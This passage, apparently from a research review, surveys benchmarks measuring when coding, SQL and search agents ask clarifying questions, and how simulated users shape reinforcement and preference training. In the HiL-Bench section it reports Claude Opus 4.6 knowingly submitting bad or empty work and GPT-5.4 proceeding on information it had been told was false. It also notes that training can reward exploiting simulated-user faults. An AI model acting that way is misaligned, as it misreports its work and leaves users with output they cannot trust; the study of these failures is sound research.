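The scores without questions are so low partly because one failed test fails the whole task, and partly because the agent has to ask the client how the tests will run its program. GPT-5.6 Luna met 37.5% of the individual requirements without asking questions and 82.7% after asking.

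GPT-6 Astra scored highest of the nine models tested, at 67%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 63%. This order is uncertain because each score has a margin of error of about nine points and Astra helped create the tasks.

The agents usually stopped asking too soon. By the end of a typical conversation, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the first request, depending on the model. Even when the client had fully explained a requirement, the agents described it wrongly 3% to 6% of the time.

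Letting the agents keep asking questions during the work lowered their scores. GPT-5.6 Luna's fell from 49% to 26% and GLM-5.3 Flash's from 39% to 13%. Li, Wang and colleagues suggest that the agents confused their earlier assumptions with the client's newer answers. They tested only these two models this way, so stronger ones might do better.

### Removed details and naturally missing ones

Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their summaries with SWE-bench issues that annotators had marked as underspecified. The SWE-bench issues more often contained code, error messages, file references, steps to reproduce the problem, links and unfinished thoughts. One for Django, a web framework, includes the names of the command, the option and the functions involved. Others have as little detail as the summaries. One for SymPy, a mathematics library, contains only a request for a way to print singularity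 functions as plain text.

The difference probably biases Ambig-SWE in two ways. First, removing clues such as error messages makes clarifying questions look more valuable than they would be with most real reports, because an agent can search for an error message and fill more gaps on its own. Second, removing these clues makes the gaps easier to notice. A real report full of technical detail can look complete and still leave out the one decision the agent needs.

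Rewritten tasks are still useful because naturally vague issues don't come with a verified complete version. Without one, researchers can't be sure what the right answer to a question would be, or whether a better result came from filling the gap. For ClarEval, Li, Wu and Chang had two experts rate the naturalness of 50 rewritten tasks and real Stack Overflow questions. The rewritten tasks averaged 4.12 out of 5 and the real questions 4.25, which isn't a significant difference. So the rewrites sound like things people write, but people may leave out different details from the ones GPT-4o removed.

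SWE-Clar's missing requirements are the closest to those in real work, because they come from what real clients asked for and later explained. On average, clients gave 69% of the later requirements within the first quarter of the recorded conversation. But clients also changed their minds, and Li, Wang and colleagues kept only the final version of each requirement. Their simulated client has every requirement from the start, while a real client may work some out only when a freelancer asks.

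## Long tasks in which the gaps appear partway

Some gaps aren't visible in the request. A request to filter records by "overall" rating looks complete until the agent opens the database and finds seven rating columns with similar labels, none marked as overall.

The example comes from HiL-Bench, and Trinh and colleagues measured how often the benchmark's gaps appear only partway through a task. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 tasks that required database queries in SQL. The model resolved 61% of the gaps by asking questions when it had access to the database and its documentation, but 11% when it had only the task description and someone to ask. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because both conflicting statements often appear in the request itself.

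The 11% reflects questions that were too broad as well as gaps that agents didn't notice. HiL-Bench's simulated user rejects broad questions, and an agent that has never seen the seven columns can hardly ask which one to use.

### How HiL-Bench works

HiL-Bench has 300 tasks, half of them software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and half SQL tasks from BIRD, two benchmarks with complete instructions. Annotators inserted 1,131 gaps, which Trinh and colleagues call blockers, an average of 3.8 per task. Missing information makes up 42% of them, ambiguous requests 36% and contradictions 22%.

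The annotators edited the code, databases and documentation as well as the requests, so that an agent couldn't find the answers in any of them. Each gap needed one exact answer that an agent couldn't guess. A missing retry count didn't qualify, for example, because an experienced developer would choose 3.

Each task then had to pass two automatic tests. In the *necessity* test, reference models attempted the task without being able to ask questions, and Trinh and colleagues kept it only if the models succeeded at most 5% of the time. This removes tasks that models can solve with a lucky guess. In the *sufficiency* test, the models received all the answers in advance, and at least one model had to succeed nearly 90% of the time (85% according to the benchmark's web page). This removes tasks that are too hard even with complete instructions.

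When an agent asks a question, a language model compares it with the list of gaps and returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise the agent sees only "irrelevant question". The score for the questions is Ask-F1:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{relevant questions}}{\text{questions asked}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{gaps resolved}}{\text{gaps in the task}} \qquad \text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

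Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different gap. Its precision is 8% and its recall is 80%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An agent that resolves the same four gaps with five questions scores 80%. An agent that resolves one gap with a single question and guesses the other four has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%, so it scores 33%, more than twice as much as the agent that asked 50 questions.

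### What the first models did

Trinh and colleagues told the agents that a knowledgeable person was available and instructed them to ask about anything they couldn't find out themselves. In the table, an agent passes a task if at least one of its three attempts succeeds, a measure called pass@3.

| Model | Tasks | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to decide to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
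|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SQL | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SQL | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | SQL | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | SQL | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
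| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

The drop in tasks passed looks large compared with the recall figures because one unresolved gap fails the whole task. Suppose Opus 4.6 has an independent 61.2% chance of resolving each gap in an SQL task with four gaps. It would resolve all four in 14% of attempts (0.612⁴), and at least one of three attempts would succeed 36% of the time, close to the 39.3% it actually achieved. By the same calculation, an agent would need to resolve about 80% of the gaps to pass 80% of the tasks within three attempts.

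The models went wrong in different ways. The GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task and mostly went ahead on mistaken assumptions. In one case, GPT-5.4 used a column despite having information that it didn't exist in the production database. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per SQL task, but only about a third were relevant.

Opus 4.6 sometimes concluded that a task was impossible and then submitted an empty result. Trinh and colleagues present this as a sign that it notices uncertainty without acting on it. In SQL runs where the model had nobody to ask, they found that it knowingly submitted bad work in 9 of the 20 failures (45%) they classed as alignment problems. When it could ask, the figure was 8 of 20, which supports their point better, though the sample is still small.

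All the models did worse on software. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about common programming practice that they fill a gap with the usual choice, whereas a missing business definition in a database is easier to detect.

### Newer models and coding products

The newest version of the paper adds GPT-5.5, which passed 29% of all tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7, which passed 27%. In October 2026, the top scores on the leaderboard run by Scale Labs were much higher: 79.67% for Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0, 66.89% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, and 65.32% for GPT-6 Astra. These appear to be pass@3 scores, like those on the benchmark's earlier leaderboard. If so, the best model now scores fairly close to what earlier models did with full information.

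The gain is too large to be noise, since each score has a margin of error of about four to five points, but it may not carry over fully to other work. A score of 79.67% corresponds to 239 of 300 tasks, so it probably includes the 200 public tasks. Developers could have trained on those or similar ones, and Trinh and colleagues had shown that such training improves a model's questions. Meta also reportedly bought a 49% nonvoting stake in Scale AI, the company behind HiL-Bench (Fortune, 2026). In *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*, Meta (2026) says its new models ask for clarification when needed, but an independent test would be stronger evidence than that claim or the leaderboard.

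How often an agent asks questions also depends on its *harness*, the software and standing instructions through which a model works. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding products. With default settings, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex passed 7% of the tasks, and Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code passed 3%. Some products discourage or block questions once the agent has moved from planning to writing code.

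With tuned instructions and an additional tool for asking, the two products reached 53% and 15%. Codex improved most with instructions that it must ask or it would fail, which raised its average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code responded more to a rule against inferring answers from the existing code. So the low default scores are partly due to product settings, and a setting that helps one product may do little for another.

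### Sorting gaps by what happens without an answer

HiL-Bench contains only gaps that stop the agent from succeeding. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and Denton, 2026) also includes less serious ones. Its tasks came from three agent benchmarks. Software identified the parts of each prompt that an agent relies on, such as the goal or a constraint, then deleted one or made it vaguer. Agents attempted each altered task several times.

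Pu and colleagues sorted the resulting 285 variants by the results of these attempts. A variant is *outcome-critical* if agents consistently fail without clarification, *divergent* if the results vary between attempts, and *benign* if agents reliably succeed without it. They discarded variants in which the deletion produced a different but valid task. These labels depend on the agents that made the attempts, so a gap that is outcome-critical for one generation of models may be benign for the next.

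When agents could question a simulated user, they recovered a significant part of their lost success, though usually not all of it. GPT-5.2 recovered fully on the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, but it asked far more often than the other models and gained much less per question than Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Pu and colleagues examined the questions that models asked on one of the three benchmarks. They found that some models often asked about details that didn't matter, while those that avoided this were much more likely to go ahead on a wrong assumption.

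Gain per question can make an agent that asks few questions look better than it is. Suppose one agent averages half a question per task and gains 10 percentage points of success, while another averages two questions and gains 20 points. The first gains 20 points per question and the second only 10. But the second agent's extra 1.5 questions added another 10 points, and by the value-of-information rule they were worth asking if the user would accept that many more questions for that much more success.

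Pu and colleagues also varied the simulated person whom the agents could ask. Agents asked more questions and made more progress overall with a supervisor who was easy to reach than with a busy executive. With the executive, they gained more from each question but failed more often. So the agents did adjust how often they asked when the prompt made clear how much of a burden a question would be.

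### When to ask during a search

An early mistake in a long search can send every later step after the wrong thing. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) built DiscoBench to test this in *When Search Agents Should Ask*. It has 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, that an agent must answer in stages by searching the web. They introduced ambiguity at 463 points in these stages, for example by replacing an identifying detail with one that several candidates share, such as their author, by adding a factual error, or by leaving open which version of something the user means or which standard to rank by. A simulated user supplies a clue if the agent asks.

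The best model, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% of the questions correctly when it had no hint that anything might be ambiguous, compared with 71.4% of unambiguous questions. The gap was larger for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 40.8% and 81.0%, so ambiguity accounted for more of its difficulty. A prompt that warned of ambiguity and encouraged questions made the models much better at detecting ambiguous points, but raised average accuracy across ten models only from 28.6% to 33.7%. With this prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 asked almost twice as many questions, and its accuracy fell slightly, from 39.8% to 38.9%.

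Asking at the right moment and asking a good question were different skills. Qwen3.6-Max had the highest share of questions on target, at 94.7%, but it asked only 0.07 per task. That is about 15 questions in the whole test, so the percentage is rough. Models often detected factual errors more easily than cases where several candidates matched, probably because a search result contradicts an error, while each matching candidate looks like a correct answer.

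Tao and colleagues also compared what agents did at 146 of the ambiguous points:

| Behaviour | Average success at that point |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked | 93.4% |
| Guessed with little searching | 56.5% |
| Searched repeatedly, then guessed | 51.9% |

They conclude that agents which keep searching have often noticed several candidates but don't ask about them. This explanation is plausible, but the figures don't show that extra searching does harm. An agent is likely to search longer at harder points, where a guess would fail more often anyway. The comparison also leaves out agents that asked without searching first, so it can't show whether searching improved the question.

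The Opus 4.6 experiment on SQL tasks suggests that waiting to ask often helps, since the model resolved few gaps before it could look at the database. But if an agent waits until it has built on an assumption, it has to redo that work when the reply contradicts the assumption. The best time to ask is therefore usually after the agent has looked for the answer and before it does anything that depends on that answer.

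Models differ in when they ask questions. In the harness used for the main HiL-Bench results, GPT models asked early, while Claude models explored more first. In Codex, GPT-5.5 explored more before asking, so the harness influences the timing of questions as well as their number. The SWE-Clar results showed that being able to ask at any time doesn't always help.

A question delays the work less when the agent doesn't have to stop for the reply. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra fills routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome, which is close to the value-of-information rule. In Codex, it can also ask a question and keep working on parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. If the user doesn't reply, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate. This would help users who step away during a long task, provided the agent can tell which parts don't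 depend on the answer.

### Users who reveal requirements as they go

Many users never write a complete request. They look at what the agent has produced and then tell it what else they want. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) modelled this with 75 coding tasks and a simulated user based on thousands of messages from real coding sessions. The simulated user starts with a vague description, inspects the agent's files after each message and adds requirements one at a time.

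The strongest models solved about half as many tasks this way as with complete instructions. Opus 4.8 fell from 50.7% to 26.7% and GPT-5.5 from 48.0% to 24.7%, and both cost more than twice as much per task. Weaker models started with lower scores, so they had less room to drop. Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 21.3% to 18.8%.

Poor asking explains only part of this. By the end of the conversation, the work of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 addressed over 90% of each task's goals on average, so they had received most of the information. Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the causes of 287 failures, with more than one label allowed. About a third of the labels were technical bugs, and another third were requirements the user had stated but the agent never implemented. Misunderstandings and bad assumptions made up about 14%. Another 12% were requirements the simulated user had never mentioned,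 which is a fault in the test.

Bugs also cause failures when the instructions are complete, so these labels don't show how much of the drop each problem caused. A second comparison gives some idea, because Raghavendra and colleagues also used a simpler simulated user who explained the requirements on request. Opus 4.8 solved 29.3% of the tasks with this user and 22.7% with the more demanding one. The higher score was still more than 20 points below its score with complete instructions.

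### Requirements the user doesn't know about

In the tests so far, the simulated user knows everything the agent needs, but real users often don't. Suppose the payment step of an online shop keeps timing out, and the owner asks for a module that retries the payment. The shop's records show that timed-out payments have usually gone through, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The owner hasn't noticed this, so an agent that asked about requirements might not find out.

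Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, use this example to explain what they call *outcome alignment*. An agent is outcome-aligned if it uses both the instruction and the project to work out what the task requires, and delivers it before the user has to discover the omission. The instruction is evidence of what the user needs, and may be incomplete or mistaken.

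TiGanEval measures this with 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. Each task has five requirements that a program can check, and the user's first instruction covers at most two of them. The agent can find the rest in the code and records or by running experiments. It succeeds only if its work meets all five. After a failed attempt, the simulated user describes the visible consequence, such as a double charge, and revises the instruction.

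Eight frontier models had success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower than when they received complete instructions for the same tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's drop was 53 points. A gap remained after four attempts, each followed by the user's feedback. In many failures, the agent had access to the evidence but never opened the relevant record, or fixed only the case the user had reported without finding the underlying rule.

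Instructing the agents to treat the request as evidence raised the share of requirements met by 16 to 34 points over instructing them to follow it literally. The agents therefore have some of this ability but don't use it reliably. As in HiL-Bench, a single missed requirement fails the task, so the success rate falls more than the share of requirements met.

### How much everyday work needs a question

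HiL-Bench's necessity test removes every task that an agent can solve without asking. The benchmark may therefore exaggerate how often an agent needs to ask in ordinary work, where it can often choose a sensible default or find the answer in the code.

Liu and colleagues provide some evidence for this objection. They examined 100 real coding sessions and found that in 44%, the first instruction covered everything the project turned out to need. In the others, 52% of the useful requirements that users added later could have been inferred from the project. Some of the rest may have occurred to users only after they saw the work, so a question at the start might not have brought them out.

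How much a model's overall pass rate suffers from not asking depends heavily on how often tasks have such gaps. On SQL tasks, Opus 4.6 passed 90.7% with full information and 39.3% when it had to decide whether to ask. If one task in ten had gaps like HiL-Bench's and the rest had none, it would pass about 86% of all tasks. If half had such gaps, it would pass 65%. HiL-Bench measures how models perform when the gaps are present, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

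The necessity test is useful for that narrower purpose. On DiscoBench, agents that guessed at an ambiguous point were right more than half the time, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the agent understood what was missing. Lucky guesses are rare on HiL-Bench, so a model that passes its tasks has almost certainly asked about the gaps.

The greater risk is tuning an agent to do well on such tasks. The rule that helped Claude Code forbade relying even on answers implied by the existing code. That works in HiL-Bench because the annotators made sure that the code held no answers, but it would be a bad rule in the real sessions, where the project would have supplied about half of the missing requirements. HiL-Bench would also fail to detect needless questions about complete tasks, like those Llama 3.1 70B asked on Ambig-SWE, because it includes no complete tasks.

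## The simulated user who answers the questions

Reinforcement learning takes far more conversations than people can supply. If GRPO samples eight conversations per task, one pass over 1,000 tasks takes 8,000 conversations. For comparison, Tang, Fan and colleagues recruited 19 people to answer an agent's questions in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) and collected 79 conversations.

Recordings aren't enough, because training keeps changing the model, and it may start asking questions that nobody asked in the recordings and that they therefore contain no replies to. A simulated user can answer new questions at any hour. It also spares people from dealing with a half-trained model, an advantage noted in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026).

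### Three designs

In Ambig-SWE, GPT-4o plays the user and answers questions with the full specification in hand. Its prompt tells it to stay in character as the person who reported the bug and to give any information in the report that the question directly concerns. Otherwise it replies "I don't have that information". In one example from Vijayvargiya and colleagues, the bug is that `InheritDocstrings` fails to handle properties. Llama 3.1 70B asked about known workarounds and got the standard refusal, while Claude Haiku 3.5 asked where the code was and got the file's path.

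HiL-Bench keeps a registry of the information missing from its tasks. Each entry has a description, the exact answer and several ways of asking for it. Llama 3.3 70B decides whether the agent's question gets a stored answer or the reply "irrelevant question". In one SQL task, the agent has to count "quick pit stops" without being told what "quick" means. If it asks for the time limit, it gets the stored definition.

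Su and Healey use the reference, or *gold*, clarifying question and reply that PACIFIC already contains. GPT-4o plays the user, returning the gold reply if the model's question means roughly the same as the gold question and "irrelevant" otherwise. Its prompt also includes the correct final answer, which GPT-4o doesn't need for the comparison and could leak.

The table applies the three sets of rules to the carryforward question, for a user who means the end of 2019.

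| The model's question | Full specification | Registry | Gold question |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which year do you mean?" | "The end of 2019." | The stored date | The gold reply, "The end of 2019." |
| "Could you provide more context?" | Perhaps the year, perhaps a restatement | "irrelevant question" | "irrelevant" |
| "Should I round the amount?" | "I don't have that information." | "irrelevant question" | "irrelevant" |

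A real user would just answer the question about rounding. The advantage of the registry and the gold question is that they give a yes-or-no result that a reward can use directly. When the simulated user is a language model that writes its own replies, something else has to judge whether each question helped.

### What a faulty simulated user would teach

Training favors whatever earns the most reward with the simulated user, including behavior that works only because of its faults.

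A simulated user may reveal facts that the model didn't ask for. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), the agent gets the removed parts of the task whenever it uses the question tool, no matter what it asks. This suits an experiment on timing because the content of the reply should stay the same. In training, however, "Could you provide more context?" would get the same reward as a precise question, so the model would gain nothing by working out what was missing. The leaks in HumanEvalComm, where GPT-3.5 gave the missing detail to models that hadn't asked for it, would teach a model not to ask at all if they happened in training.

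The simulated user may also know too much. People who report a bug seldom know which files need changing, but Ambig-SWE's simulated user does. A model trained with it could learn to ask the user for things it should look up in the code. Vijayvargiya and colleagues included the file list to track how agents use such information, and they say they weren't trying to simulate real users. The prompt in *AskToAct* (2025) limits the simulated user to information in the task description and tells it to reply "I do not know the answer" to everything else. The training method CLARITI addresses the problem by rewarding questions that the user can answer.

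A judge that checks questions against a registry can reject good ones. Compared with human labels, HiL-Bench's judge had a precision of 97% and a recall of 91%, so it rejected about one relevant question in eleven. Trinh and colleagues consider this the more harmful kind of error, and they added new phrasings to the tasks with the lowest recall until recall passed 85%. The new phrasings don't help with useful questions about something the annotators never listed, and if training penalizes rejected questions, the model learns not to ask them.

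The gold question is stricter still. In one PACIFIC conversation, a user who has been asking about cheese asks for "the percentage change in net sales in that period". The gold question is which product category the user means, and the reply is frozen kefir. If an assistant asked "Do you mean cheese or total sales?", a real person would say "neither" and name frozen kefir, but GPT-4o might return "irrelevant".

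Rules about the form of a question also have side effects. *AskToAct*'s simulated user refuses to answer several questions at once, and HiL-Bench's judge answers at most one gap per question. Both rules stop a model from asking about everything at once to see what it can learn, but they also teach it to spread its questions over several messages, even when the user would rather answer them all in one.

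Finally, most simulated users never lose patience. If the twentieth question gets as helpful a reply as the first, and the reward doesn't penalize questions, the model learns that asking more has no downside. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) prompts the simulated user to minimize effort and let the assistant ask for details. This makes replies shorter, but doesn't make the user give up.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured how simulated users differ from real ones by having 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in 165 customer-service tasks. The models were more cooperative than people, gave complete information early and rarely showed frustration. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course without objecting, whereas people pushed back. As a result, agents succeeded more often with simulated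 users. On an index from 0 to 100 that combines behavior, task success and ratings of the agent, people scored 92.7 when compared with other people, while the best model scored 76.0. Models with greater general ability weren't reliably more realistic users.

Telling a model to behave more like a person may not be enough to make it a realistic simulated user. In *AutoSim* (2026), a model playing someone searching for information wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Different prompts changed averages like this one, but a classifier could still easily tell the simulated sessions from real ones. Changing the model's weights worked better than changing the prompt.

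### Ask2Decide

Tang and colleagues used a benchmark, Ask2Decide, to study both which questions matter and how people answer them. It has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses. The agent gets a short request and a set of records that are incomplete or out of date. An *operator*, either a person or a simulated user, knows the facts that the records lack. The operator answers only questions about a specific object, so asking "Any other constraints?" reveals nothing.

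In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. The records list 11:40 as vehicle 1's return deadline, but today it must be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, but this deadline doesn't affect the best plan. Tang and colleagues call a fact like vehicle 2's deadline a *twin* because it has no effect on the best plan, even though it sounds as important as a fact that does.

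An optimization solver determines which facts matter. A plan *x* has a loss ℓ of 0 if it is the best possible and 1 if nobody could carry it out. Otherwise the loss is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to 1. For a hidden fact *h*, the solver compares the problem without the fact, θ, with the problem that includes it, θ₊ₕ:

$$\Delta_h = \min_x \max\{\ell(x;\theta),\ \ell(x;\theta_{+h})\}$$

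Δ is the loss that the safest plan still risks if the agent doesn't know whether the fact holds. It is zero when the same plan is best either way. In a candy-making task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe, so its Δ is zero once the other facts are known. The price of maltose changes the best recipe and has a Δ of 0.093.

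The value of a fact depends on what else the agent knows. Vehicle 1's deadline has a Δ of 0.353 for an agent with only the records and 0.007 for one that knows all the other facts. A 25-minute limit on rides has a Δ of 0 for the first agent and 0.141 for the second. The benchmark has 235 hidden facts. Of these, 131 matter when the agent knows the rest, and 95 are twins.

In the human study, the 19 participants answered in their own words questions that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash asked about 22 of the tasks. They read the hidden facts from notes and could see whether each plan would work. An ordinary simulated user, also run on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, got the same notes and rules in a single prompt.

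The simulated user wrote longer replies than people did and gave more information about mistakes. After an incorrect plan, it left out the fact needed to correct the plan in 7% of replies, while people left it out in 43%, often saying only that the plan was wrong.

A model trained with the more forthcoming user could learn to make a silent assumption, submit its guess and wait for the correction. In the study, the difference had little effect on the final plans. With the simulated user, 49% of first plans were infeasible, compared with 33% with people. After up to two revisions, those rates fell to 6% and 8%.

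Tang and colleagues then used the human replies to calibrate a new simulated user, CalOp, which produces each reply in three steps:

1. A program draws the type of reply at random, at the rates observed in nine of the participants. It decides, for example, whether to reject a plan with or without an explanation, how many facts to give and how long the reply should be.
2. A language model selects the facts that the agent's message literally asks about.
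3. A second call to the model writes the reply at the chosen length, with real replies from other tasks as examples of style.

| | People | Uncalibrated | CalOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters per reply | 24.2 | 35.1 | 25.3 |
| Facts disclosed per reply | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
| Correcting fact omitted after a wrong plan | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Loss of the final plan | 0.117 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

Calibration cut the average distance between simulated and human replies across 11 measures by almost half, from 0.395 to 0.213. About 1% of CalOp's answers were wrong or invented. The comparison somewhat overstates CalOp's similarity to people, because it includes replies from the nine participants who supplied the rates. The differences in the final plans are within the margin of error. *JumpStarter* (2024) describes a similar calibration, based on 16 recorded sessions, to make a simulated user less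 compliant.

Tang and colleagues tested four models on all 43 tasks, with CalOp as the operator. They scored the first plan, because an agent whose plan is rejected learns that something is missing even if it never asked.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan infeasible | Loss, first plan | Loss, all facts given | Loss, final plan | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
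| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 3% | 0% |

All four models planned much better when they had every fact from the start, so most of the loss came from missing information. Asking more questions didn't necessarily help. On the 17 tasks in the benchmark's main set of large problems, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task but learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet rejections alone reduced its loss from 0.98 to 0.62.

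The comparison with twins is a little unfair to the models. The solver has vehicle 2's return deadline, 10:40, and can determine that it doesn't affect the plan. The agent has to ask for the deadline, and a much earlier one might have changed the plan. Asking about vehicle 2 could therefore be sensible under the value-of-information rule, which averages over the possible replies. The low share of relevant facts learned is stronger evidence that the models ask poorly than the small difference between relevant facts and twins.

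### From simulated users to real people

Suh and colleagues tested whether the choice of simulated user affects how well a trained assistant works with people. They used GRPO to train copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on conversations of up to five turns, varying only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a user. Another was the same language model, fine-tuned on messages that real people had sent to chatbots. Two other language models scored each conversation to provide the reward.

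Then 283 people worked on a piece of writing, such as a blog post, with two assistants side by side, and chose the better response at each of at least five turns. The assistant trained with the role-playing user won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained original, which is no detectable improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user won 58.1% against the original and 57.3% against the assistant trained with the role-playing user.

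This did not show in the training scores. The first assistant had improved from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100 with the role-playing user it was trained with. When Suh and colleagues paired it with the fine-tuned user, it scored only 72.9, while the assistant trained with that user scored 82.5. The second assistant also scored 88.7 with the role-playing user, which had not been part of its training.

Making the role-playing user more realistic helped, but less than using the fine-tuned user. On WildBench, which uses requests from real users, the assistant trained with the basic role-playing user beat the original assistant 55% of the time. Adding real opening messages and varied personas raised this to 61%, and the fine-tuned user raised it to 68%. A larger model brought a significant gain for the fine-tuned user but not for the role-playing one.

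These results seem to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' index, on which UserLM-8B, fine-tuned on the same kind of chatbot messages, scored 62.0, below GPT-4o's 71.2. The difference in tasks may explain this. A customer who wants to change a flight has to convey exact details, and a small model trained on general chat may do this badly even if it writes like a person. A simulated user that suits writing tasks may therefore be a poor choice for training an agent to ask about software requirements.

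Suh and colleagues also didn't measure clarifying questions. People judged whole responses, and on WildBench the choice of simulated user made no significant difference to performance in mathematics or coding, where an answer depends more on the assistant's skill. So the study shows that gains with a simulated user can disappear with real people, but not how often a model trained to ask clarifying questions would ask people too many or too few. Testing such a model with a simulated user it hasn't trained with is an easy first check, since in this experiment it exposed the same weakness as the study with people.

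## Training on the result of the whole conversation

A clarifying question can earn credit in training if the conversation continues after it. The model asks, a simulated user replies, the model answers, and the checker scores the answer. An *outcome reward* depends only on this final result, and training applies it to everything the model wrote, including the question.

In the earlier group of eight responses to the carryforward question, five gave the 2018 amount that the user wanted, two gave the 2019 amount and one asked for the year. If the user then supplies the year and the model gives the right amount, six of the eight conversations score 1, and each of those six has an advantage of about +0.58. Training now reinforces asking for the year instead of penalizing it, but it reinforces the five lucky guesses just as strongly.

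The question comes out ahead only if the same wording also appears with a user who means 2019:

| Response | Advantage, user means 2018 | Advantage, user means 2019 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 amount (five) | +0.58 | −0.77 | −0.10 |
| 2019 amount (two) | −1.73 | +1.29 | −0.22 |
| Question, then the right amount (one) | +0.58 | +1.29 | +0.93 |

If every user in the training data meant 2018, the model could still learn to guess, so the data needs users who mean different things by the same words.

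### Relabeling preferences after the user replies

Preference training has a similar problem when people compare only the next reply, because a finished answer can look better than a question that hasn't led anywhere yet. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that this is why assistants so often presume one interpretation. They therefore labeled preferences only after simulating the next two turns:

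1. A model fine-tuned on example questions from GPT-4 proposes six clarifying questions, and another model gives a direct answer.
2. For each answer that annotators had found, a simulated user who expects that answer replies to each question.
3. A separate model reads the reply and gives a final answer.
4. Each question scores the share of users who got the answer they expected. The direct answer scores the share who expected it, and wins any tie.

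If two users each meant a different year, "Which year do you mean?" would score 2/2 and "73,260" would score 1/2. If both users meant 2019, both responses would score 2/2, and the direct answer would win the tie.

The model then learns from pairs of responses through *direct preference optimization*, or DPO. For a request *h* with a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻, DPO adjusts the model π to increase

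$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(r^+ \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r^+ \mid h)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(r^- \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r^- \mid h)}\right)$$

where π_ref is a fixed copy of the model from before this stage, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the model may depart from the copy. In short, the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

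Zhang and colleagues tested the method on AmbigQA with three small models, now several generations old. The table shows the F1 score between the answers the simulated users received and the answers they expected.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, imitating example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, questions ranked by a single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
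| Always asks, questions ranked by the simulated outcome | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Asks or answers, ranked by the simulated outcome | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Ranking questions by their outcome beat ranking them with the reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points, which shows that a single-turn reward model is poor at picking the most useful question. Both rankings compared questions only with other questions, so the result doesn't test the speculation that single-turn ratings favor direct answers over questions.

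Some of the gain may also come from the simulated user. Asking raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 even on questions with only one annotated answer. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that clarifying questions help models recover correct answers in general. But their simulated user has access to the expected answer when it writes its replies. They discarded replies that contained the answer, but a reply can still hint at it, and a real person who asks a factual question usually doesn't know the answer.

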